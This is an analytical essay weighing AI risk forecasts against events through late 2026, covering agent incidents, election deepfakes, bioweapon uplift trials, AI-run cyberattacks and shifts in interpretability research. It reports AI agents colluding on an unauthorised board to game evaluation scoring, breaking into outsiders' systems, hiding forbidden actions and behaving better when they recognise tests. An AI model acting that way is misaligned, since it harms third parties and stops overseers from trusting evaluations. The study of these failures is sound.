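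Both replies depend on how likely an unsafe model is to behave well, which neither side estimates. Suppose a safe model has a 99% chance of behaving well in ordinary use, and an unsafe model has a 95% chance because training has taught it to. If someone initially thought the two equally likely, seeing good behaviour would lower their probability that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 49%, while seeing bad behaviour would raise it to 83%. But if an unsafe model has only a 50% chance of behaving well, good behaviour lowers the probability to 34%. Conservation of expected evidence requires Yudkowsky and Soares to treat good behaviour as some evidence of safety, but it can be much weaker evidence than bad behaviour is of danger. The cookie example is less persuasive than it looks because nobody has trained the colleague on millions of examples of bringing cookies.

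In an online appendix to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they think fit their theory, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all recognisably human failings, so the cases support a theory of "human drives" instead. But people have done almost everything at some time, so a theory that AI will behave like some human or other would be at least as hard to refute as Yudkowsky and Soares's. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay at the Effective Altruism Forum also pointed out that a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness would be dangerous enough.

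Another commenter there denied that MIRI deserved credit for predicting that AI would exploit badly designed rewards. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles. In 2004, a Lego robot that earned points for staying on a track moved back and forth along one straight stretch. Specialists knew about these failures before MIRI did most of its work on the subject. To pass Lakatos's test, MIRI would have needed to predict something that these failures did not already suggest.

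The book responds to the demand for testing by arguing that people will get only one critical try. Until an AI is strong enough to take over, its developers can experiment on it and correct it. After that, any serious mistake is fatal, so methods tested only on weaker AI have to work the first time on stronger AI. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp boundary. They give the example of Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but can't take over the world. They expect AI to spend a long time in that middle range while people find and fix problems, and they note that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in this way.

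Gradual progress gives developers more attempts, but there will still be a first time when failure would be irreversible. The disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker AI carry over to that first case. They might not if a stronger AI can recognise tests or has options that its predecessors lacked. Researchers can already partly test this by checking whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next before developers adjust them. Yudkowsky's institute was more optimistic in 2010, when he and colleagues wrote that as advanced AI approached, it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risks.

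Yudkowsky has also argued that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. His defenders cite chess, where an amateur who can't predict any of a program's moves can still be sure of losing to it. The principle is right, but the amateur can be sure because such programs have won thousands of games, and superintelligence has no comparable record. Theories that predict an endpoint well usually predict something about the path too. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month.

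Optimistic forecasts are also hard to falsify. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to notice and correct problems in time, but they don't say how many serious incidents, or what kind, would show that this isn't working. Optimists could predict that dangerous behaviour will become rarer with each generation as abilities grow, and that testers will catch each new kind before it affects outsiders. Pessimists could predict that corrections will repeatedly fail on stronger models, and that models will behave better when they think someone is watching. Neither side had published dated predictions like these with probabilities, so the charge of unfalsifiability is fair to both and does little to help choose between them.

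### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. METR's investigation, published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers.

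Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that were meant to be simulations. The models had been told that nothing was real, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

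A separate case suggests that confusion about reality wasn't the only cause. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a test it ran in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person, the attack rate didn't fall. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful.

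This is an observed case of the gap between knowing and caring that Yudkowsky had insisted on. It also revives part of the older worry about literal-minded machines. Claude understood its task, as Barnett would expect, but gave too little weight to everything its developers had not spelled out, rather like the broom. Barnett's claim that language models usually do what people mean still holds for ordinary conversations, but it looks weaker for agents that work for a long time towards a measurable result.

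These incidents can be compared with two accounts. The first is the early threat model, in its familiar version where an AI has lasting goals of its own. The other says only that developers train agents to finish tasks and score well, and that some agents learn to do so at other people's expense:

| What happened | AI with lasting goals of its own | AI trained too hard to succeed at tasks |
|---|---|---|
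| Agents looked for information about scoring | Expected, since information helps with most goals | Expected, and more specifically |
| Agents broke into outsiders' systems | Expected if access was useful | Expected if training rewarded results more than restraint |
| Claude made no attempt at concealment in Anthropic's four cases | Surprising, because a patient AI would avoid exposure | Expected |
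| Hundreds of agents joined one attack | Not a focus of the early texts | Possible, but not clearly predicted |
| Claude attacked a target after being told it was real | Expected, since knowing isn't caring | Expected if the task outweighed the harm |

The second account fits slightly better, mainly because the agents acted so openly. An AI hiding its aims until it could win would have had no reason to expose itself for a test score. Their openness is evidence against long-term scheming by these models, but not against instrumental convergence. Bostrom expected agents to seek information and resources for almost any goal, even one as petty as doing well in an evaluation. These agents went far outside their assigned task to get a better score, which is a bigger step than a simulated bicycle riding in circles.

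Lifland's more recent threat model, in which work continues despite warning signs, fits the year's events better than a sudden takeover by a single program. It also allows for many copies of an AI working together. But a few incidents can't show that these models would try to take control if they were more capable, and practising hacking was part of the task they were given in the tests. The number of agents can also mislead, because seven hundred agents that share the same training and read the same message board don't make their decisions independently.

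Although the incidents caused no serious damage, they are some evidence against the optimists' view. Isolation failed at two leading companies, and the agents affected outsiders' systems before anyone stopped them. The 2024 respondent's test required a very capable AI that follows instructions as intended, without blatant disobedience. The agents of 2026 were less capable than the test required, and their behaviour already fell short of it. However, the companies discovered and disclosed the incidents while they could still retrain or restrict the models, which is how Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safer.

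Newer Claude models attacked less often when the UK institute ran them through the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could mean either that Anthropic's corrections worked or that the models got better at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. Researchers could better distinguish these explanations by measuring the attack rate separately for models that have no reason to suspect a test.

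## Revising predictions of AI misuse

The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so against their developers' wishes. In *misuse*, the AI does what its user asks, and the user wants to hurt or deceive people. For a predicted misuse to cause harm, five links have to hold at once:

- Capability: an AI can do something that would really help an attacker.
- Access: the attacker can use that AI, despite its price and its safeguards.
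- A willing actor: somebody wants to do this particular kind of harm.
- Practical obstacles: the attacker can get past whatever the AI doesn't help with, such as laboratory skill or the indifference of voters.
- Weak defences: the target doesn't stop the attack.

If the harm doesn't happen, at least one link was missing, but a year without an attack gives little indication of which. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five links hold in a given year with independent probabilities of 50%, 90%, 80%, 20% and 90%. The chance of an attack is their product, about 6.5%. After a year without one, the probability that AI has the capability falls only from 50% to 47%, and the probability that attackers can get past the obstacles falls from 20% to 14%. If someone sells a kit that raises attackers' chance of getting past the obstacles to 80%, and the other probabilities keep their original values,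 the yearly chance of an attack becomes 26%, even though the AI hasn't improved.

The conditions for AI misuse aren't independent, since a better AI also removes obstacles and attracts new users. Several conditions can be met at once, so a long period without the predicted misuse may end abruptly.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, and held back the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. It released the model in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. In August OpenAI wrote that it would probably release the largest version within months, unless a partner's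 findings or malicious use of the second-largest version changed its mind.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss the model's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for these uses and no actual cases.

OpenAI attributed the lack of misuse mostly to GPT-2's limited capability, and expected misuse to become more likely once the output was more reliable and coherent. Its evidence for this was mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had already trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. But the next-largest version scored 6.72, so withholding the full model was preventing very little.

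OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 can't explain much of the lack of misuse, because a copy of the full model was soon available elsewhere. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy after using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI acknowledged that determined people could copy such models without its help.

OpenAI also might not have noticed misuse of GPT-2. Its detector caught about 95% of text from the full model. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and 1% of the posts on a website came from GPT-2, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 95 of the 100 from GPT-2 and 495 of the 9,900 written by people. Only 16% of the flagged posts would be from GPT-2.

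Critics still remember GPT-2 as a false alarm. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said the field had to create its own examples of how to handle high-stakes research. OpenAI had predicted only that GPT-2 might do some damage and that the problem would grow with larger models. Etzioni was probably right about the fanfare, though, because few people outside the field noticed how limited this prediction was.

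### Elections

In Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, AI propaganda becomes steadily more powerful, a patchwork of regulations fails to contain it, and by the mid-2020s people look back on 2021 as a time of less censorship and polarisation. He has since acknowledged that AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared, though he didn't say how much of it there was. When a critic used the remark against AI 2027, Kokotajlo pointed out that it was about the older scenario and that AI 2027 shows hardly any AI propaganda by mid-2026.

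Many people expected AI misuse to disrupt elections in 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries holding national votes. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Recent incidents supported the concern. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fabricated recording seemed to capture a party leader discussing how to rig the vote, and in January 2024 a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in their primary.

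Researchers who counted *deepfakes* (convincing fabricated images, video or audio of real people) in 2024 elections found surprisingly few. The Alan Turing Institute identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British election, and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social topics that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

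Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, classified every case in a worldwide database kept by the magazine WIRED. In half of them, there was no intent to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for example, had used AI presenters so that the government couldn't identify and arrest them. For the deceptive half, the researchers estimated that similar content would have been cheap to make without AI, for instance by hiring an impressionist or putting a false caption on an old photograph.

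They concluded that production had never been the bottleneck, because people mostly accept misinformation that suits what they already believe, and there was already plenty of it. AI had therefore eased a step in the chain that was not limiting misinformation. This fits OpenAI's October 2024 report that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations that used its models, so willing actors had access, but had seen none of them use AI to build a viral audience.

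The counts are incomplete because journalists' databases contain only the deepfakes that journalists noticed, which are probably the clumsier or more popular ones. The databases would also miss most AI-written text and anything sent in private messages. The findings are therefore much better evidence against widespread viral deepfakes than against AI influence in general.

Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (November 2026) reported that, by one count, spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2026 US midterms was over 3,000 times that of 2024, which implies the 2024 figure was at most about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups paid for about 90% of the ads. Some ads used AI only in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, such as a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137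 million on AI-made ads...* (October 2026) reported that more than 70% of the 220 AI videos found by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, didn't disclose that they used AI.

A forecast that AI-made content would become common in election campaigns was one election too early. The content came from official campaigns and their allies, rather than the foreign trolls most people had worried about.

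The $187 million is the amount spent promoting the ads, so it measures their volume. It overstates what AI added, because without AI the campaigns would presumably have spent much of the money promoting ordinary ads. Ordinary ads have very little effect on voters. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context*, ran 59 experiments on about 34,000 people and found that seeing an ad shifted voting intentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points. A deepfake might do better if viewers believe it, or worse if they notice and resent it, but spending figures can't show which.

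AI can be more persuasive in conversation. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 election. Likely Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the measured effect of typical ads in earlier elections. Likely Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved 1.5 points towards him. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and a campaign would have to get undecided voters to choose to do the same. If people start asking their everyday AI assistants how to vote, that obstacle disappears, and the older threat model becomes much more plausible than the record of deepfakes suggests.

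### Biological weapons

A biological attack requires knowledge and practical skill that few people have. In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could supply the missing knowledge and skill, allowing many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. The three years ended in July 2026. The absence of such an attack doesn't refute his warning, which was about what AI would make possible. Researchers can only check that by measuring uplift, meaning how much AI adds to people's ability to carry out an attack.

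Early evidence was weak. In 2023, MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues described a class in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and got information the researchers found alarming. No comparison group used an ordinary search engine, so it was unclear what the chatbots had added.

Later studies included that comparison. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research organisation RAND, had small teams plan a hypothetical attack, and experts rated how workable the plans were. OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024) set written tasks and graded the answers. Anthropic ran a small planning trial with Claude Opus 4 and reported it in the model's system card, the safety report published with it in May 2025. Hong and colleagues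 (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, moved from paper to a real laboratory, with harmless tasks standing in for dangerous ones. All four compared people who had only the internet with people who also had AI:

| Study | Participants and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Small teams, planning for seven weeks | No significant difference between the plans |
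| OpenAI | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, written tasks | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
| Anthropic | Small groups, up to two days to write a plan | Scores with AI 2.53 times as high |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks in a laboratory | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it completed the core tasks |

The first three suggest that AI's help with planning grew considerably between early 2024 and mid-2025, although the tasks differed too much for a strict comparison. Another trial from early 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices were about four times as accurate with AI on biology problems that can be solved at a computer.

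The laboratory result suggests that practical obstacles limit what novices can do with good advice, since most of those who had it still couldn't do the work by hand. The trial provides some evidence for this, but less than its 153 participants might imply. The percentages correspond to about four people who finished with AI and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. The trial also used AI models from mid-2025, which newer models had surpassed by the time the results came out.

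The case of Aum Shinrikyo can support either side of the debate over AI misuse. In the 1990s the Japanese cult had money, laboratories, trained scientists and willing leaders, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, so the obstacles are evidently high. However, the cult lacked competence, which a very good AI adviser might provide.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters that block help with biological weapons and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but had not concluded that it was. In July, OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

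No attack had prompted either decision, and waiting for one would have made little sense. A few years without an attack are weak evidence of whether a risk is small or a tenth that size. Companies learn far more from a trial with a few dozen volunteers.

The weakness of this approach is that companies may never be able to rule out the risk. A company that tightens safeguards when a trial shows uplift should be prepared to loosen them when a trial shows none, but neither company had said how large or realistic such a trial would have to be. A laboratory study several times the size of Hong and colleagues' that used current models and found no measurable benefit would be a good reason to lower the estimate. An absence of attacks after 2025 would be harder to interpret, because it might be partly due to safeguards blocking requests.

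### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough that it is informative when a predicted increase doesn't occur, and forecasts of AI's effect on them were unusually explicit. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre states its predictions on a fixed scale, on which "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%. In January 2024, its report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. It added that a rise in the number, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had managed to use AI effectively.

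The agency also rated how much AI would help each kind of attacker with each stage of an attack. It expected AI to help unskilled criminals most with *phishing*, the use of fake messages to steal passwords or plant malicious software. It expected AI not to help them move through a network once they were inside. More advanced uses would need expertise, money and good data, and were unlikely before 2025.

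The next year seemed to bear out the sceptics. In January 2025, Google's security researchers reported on how government-backed hackers were using Gemini, its AI model. Computer Weekly quotes their conclusion that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". The hackers used it for troubleshooting, research and writing, and the researchers saw no sign of new capabilities. *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks—yet* (Lazzaro, 2025) summarises the finding in its title. The predicted gain in capability had not appeared, and Google had direct evidence of this from its own users, although hackers with more advanced techniques to hide might have used a model that Google couldn't monitor.

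That explanation held for ten months, until Google (2025) reported in November that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were experimenting with malware that used AI to rewrite itself. A week later, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per target. Claude also made things up, including passwords that didn't work, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

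The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to National Technology's *‘Highly significant’ cyber-attacks rise by almost 50%, warns NCSC*. For the year to August 2026, ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports only 80. The categories may not match exactly, and neither total shows how many attacks involved AI. But someone who applied the agency's 2024 test literally would have judged the prediction confirmed in the first year and refuted in the second.

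The NCSC dates the rise from September 2026, immediately after that second year ended. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out an attack step by step. Security professionals had built these tools to test their own clients' defences. The one attracting most attention was Artex. In the United States, Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the FBI had traced attacks with Artex back to at least August, and AI-enabled campaigns against government and other critical sectors to at least October. The forecasts compare with these events as follows:

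| NCSC forecast | Made | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More attacks, with more impact, within two years | January 2024 | A marked rise, about eight months after the deadline |
| Unskilled attackers gain most in phishing | January 2024 | The new tools mainly search for and exploit weak points |
| Criminals will adapt AI security-testing tools | May 2025 | Correct |
| Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | May 2025 | Attacks largely automated, but mostly on familiar weaknesses |

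The last two come from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The final one can't be settled yet. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the FBI as saying "largely", which falls short of "fully", and people could dispute what counts as "advanced". Even a clear counterexample would count only modestly against the forecast, since the NCSC had left about a 30% chance of being wrong.

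In 2026, attackers gained easier access to AI models, which the NCSC blamed on cheap, capable open models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones. The frameworks also meant that attackers no longer needed the skill and patience to try every way in. Defences had long been weak, which the NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes to years of "tech on the cheap". The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the threat was growing because attackers could now find, at scale, weaknesses that organisations had previously got away with.

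According to Martin, the NCSC said both that the tools gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get and that the tools were "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if the tools mainly lower costs. To use invented numbers, if breaking into a small firm earns a criminal $2,000 on average but takes $5,000 worth of skilled labour, the attack isn't worth attempting. If an AI agent can do the same work for $50, every such firm becomes worth attacking, even though nobody has discovered a new technique. Attackers' costs can therefore fall for years with no visible result, then drop below the expected earnings for thousands of targets at once.

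Some of the rise may not reflect additional attacks, because attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, and investigators who have learned to recognise Artex will find more of it. But figures from Japan suggest that attacks also became more frequent. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the daily rate, counting breaches made with or without AI. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

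The damage is also hard to judge. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* lists intrusions into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and systems at the Agriculture Department. US officials reportedly suspect that hackers linked to China used Artex, but the agencies had not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it. The NCSC thinks good basic security could prevent nearly everything it has seen. It finds the current tools noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may not be.

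Anyone who dropped the threat model in January 2025 because little misuse had occurred made a mistake. AI was known to be too weak for much misuse, but it was improving, so the absence could not be expected to last. Anthropic's tests in 2025 showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months, a rate that would increase them sixteenfold in two years.

The NCSC revised its forecast more sensibly during the same quiet period, keeping the threat but changing the mechanism. In January 2024 it expected AI to help mainly with phishing, but by May 2025 it thought the most significant development would be AI that finds and exploits software flaws. It could reasonably also have lowered the probability of a large rise in 2025 and said which improvement in AI would raise that probability again.

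The rise confirms the prediction that AI would make attacks more numerous and cheaper, but not the separate prediction that AI would disable power or water supplies. The NCSC has now put a date on a similar prediction, warning that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

### Crying wolf

At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". A broader version of the objection is that people have always panicked about new technology, from trains to electricity, and always been wrong.

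The broader version of the argument is weak. Hardly anyone expected trains to end the world, though Victorian doctors worried that the motion could drive passengers mad. Even if people had expected it, a list of mistaken fears would show only that some fears are mistaken. People also feared some technologies too little, such as leaded petrol and asbestos.

Roose's version depends on what the advocates had predicted. Critics commonly cite three examples, none of which was a prediction that the next model would be a disaster. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 over concerns about spam and fake news. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models gave no date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away. People can also propose regulating a model because it might cause harm, without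 predicting that it will.

That reply is right about most of the examples, but it excuses the advocates too easily. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed strict rules for AI trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP, arguing that such models could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a freely downloadable model above the lower limit that summer, and it turned out to pose no existential risk. Whether or not this counts as a failed prediction, people who heard the warning and then used the model had reason to take the next warning less seriously.

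False alarms reduce how much a group's warnings should be trusted, and the reduction can be calculated. Suppose that 10% of the dangers people might warn about are real, and that a group warns about 90% of the real ones. If it also warns about 5% of the imaginary ones, a danger it warns about has a 67% chance of being real. If it warns about 60% of the imaginary ones, the chance falls to 14%. Its warnings are then nearly worthless, but the false alarms don't make the danger any less likely than the original 10%. Aesop's villagers were right to stop trusting the boy, but they should have kept guarding the sheep, because his lies weren't evidence about whether a wolf would come.

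A low probability can also justify a precaution. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, it is worth buying whenever the chance of the loss is above 1%, so it can be worth buying even if it turns out to be unnecessary nearly every time. This is a better defense of the companies' decisions about biological weapons than of confident public warnings.

Critics have a better argument when they ask who benefits from a warning. AI companies look important when they describe their products as dangerous, and security firms sell protection. This is a good reason to prefer evidence from sources with less to gain, such as Japan's breach reports or a randomised laboratory trial, and to discount a company's own account of how alarming its model is. But it doesn't justify ignoring AI misuse, because companies also lose customers, and sometimes permission to release a model,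 when others believe their warnings.

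## Changing strategies when their assumptions fail

A theory of change includes a prediction that if certain people do certain work, some protection will exist by the time anyone needs it. This prediction can fail even if the threat model is still correct, because the research was too hard, finished too late, or went unused. Anyone who was counting on the safeguard should then see the danger as larger, whereas the absence of a predicted harm usually makes the danger look smaller.

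People can also be right to leave a strategy that hasn't failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ambitious research programme has a 50% chance of success, a 40% chance of being in time if it succeeds, and a 50% chance of companies then using the result, which gives it a 10% chance of helping. A more modest tool might have an 80% chance of working, a 90% chance of being in time and a 60% chance of being used, or 43% overall. If the ambitious result would remove 80% of the risk and the modest one only 20%, their expected reductions are similar, at 8% and 8.6%. But if dangerous AI now looks likely to arrive sooner, and the ambitious programme's chance of being in time falls to 20%, its expected reduction halves to 4%, even though the research itself has had no setbacks.

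### Reading a network from the inside

Training an AI sets billions of numbers that nobody chooses by hand. Developers can look at all of them and still not know why the AI did something. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* says a full account might let developers turn down the parts of a model that produce cheating or deception, find the exact cause of strange behaviour, and watch a model at work with something like a near-perfect brain scan. That would answer the worry that an unsafe AI might behave well until it is powerful.

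In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

Researchers first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, but mostly didn't find them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea that replaced this assumption in 2023, which is that combinations of neurons represent concepts. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs, so a network could store far more concepts than it has neurons.

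A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this packing. It takes the list of neuron activities at one moment, x, and rebuilds it from a long catalogue of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each of which ought to stand for one concept:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the f values, so that most of them are zero and only a few concepts are active at once. If the catalogue were complete and each entry represented the concept it appeared to, researchers could identify which concepts a model was using.

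The obvious alternative is a *linear probe*, which doesn't need a catalogue. In a simple version, a researcher averages the network's activity over many texts about cats and gets, say, (0.8, 0, 0.35) for three neurons. She uses these averages as weights, multiplying each neuron's activity on a new text by its weight and adding the results. A text with activity (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.83 and probably involves cats, while one with (0, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.04 and probably doesn't.

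Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind expected a detector built from a few meaningful concepts found by an autoencoder to work better than a linear probe on unfamiliar material. A probe can rely on accidental features of its training examples, such as their tone. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested both methods at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They reported that on kinds of request unlike the training examples, the autoencoders did worse than the linear probes, which also needed little compute.

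Stricter tests gave worse results for sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders at first seemed promising for some tasks, such as spotting poor-quality data, but simpler methods then achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these findings as substantially more negative than those the same researchers had posted a few months earlier. It also warns that reconstruction error, which newer autoencoders had steadily reduced, may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

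Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) acknowledges that the team spent six months after the 2023 breakthrough reducing the autoencoders' reconstruction error without learning much about whether the resulting catalogue of features was any good. Nobody knew how low the error needed to be. The team learned more from tasks where the method could clearly fail. Without those tasks, it would have struggled to drop autoencoders with confidence.

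The team gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. It now starts from a problem that matters for safety, tries the simplest method first, and limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that can test whether an insight is real. It still uses autoencoders to discover things nobody thought to look for, and it doesn't rule out that the ambitious programme could work with more time. But Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reported that Nanda thought his most ambitious earlier vision was probably dead.

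Its favourite example of the new approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team compared the network's activity on two prompts, one that looked like a test and one that didn't, to find a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction while the model worked, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better at this than the single pair of prompts. The subtraction made the safety test useful again, though the 8% isn't exact, since the method only partly removed the model's recognition of the test and might have had side effects.

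In a companion post, Google DeepMind chose new theories of change that don't need near-complete understanding. For instance, if a model plants a security flaw in monitoring code, investigators need to know whether it was scheming or confused. They can gather evidence about that one act without proving that the model is safe in general, and the team considers this narrower problem much more tractable.

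Anthropic's own team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, but most of Lindsey's reasons for the change concern new needs. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs and written reasoning may miss more. Claude models had also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and this behaviour needed explaining. The team kept its basic research on how models think, but at a coarser level than single components. Tools that translate a network's activity into text were working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on them,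 though not yet well enough to be a main line of defence. Amodei's 2027 goal will be missed unless these tools improve quickly.

Both teams may have left just as the original plan started to look better. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued that networks had never been as tangled as they seemed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he showed that a well-known neuron in an image-recognition model, which responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, responds to pointed things in general, including cats' faces and pool tables but not snail shells. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With modern AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning.

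The sampling error on that 70% is only about four points either way. It is harder to tell whether "one main meaning" is the same standard as before, and Zvi Mowshowitz cautions in *I Can See Everything* that the old and new figures aren't directly comparable. Nanda has a more basic doubt, that knowing what each neuron mostly does may not reveal what several do together. If some behaviour depends on ten neurons and researchers have an independent 70% chance of understanding each, they have only a 3% chance of understanding all ten. At 90%, Cammarata's preliminary estimate for a much newer model, the chance is still only 35%.

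That seems a fair reason for Google DeepMind and Anthropic not to reverse course at once, but not for everyone else to stop. Google DeepMind had tested autoencoders, and the failure of one method doesn't make the aim hopeless. The case against full understanding rested partly on the belief that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. If Cammarata is right, that belief was wrong, and people who gave up on full understanding because of it should reconsider.

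### MIRI turns to governments

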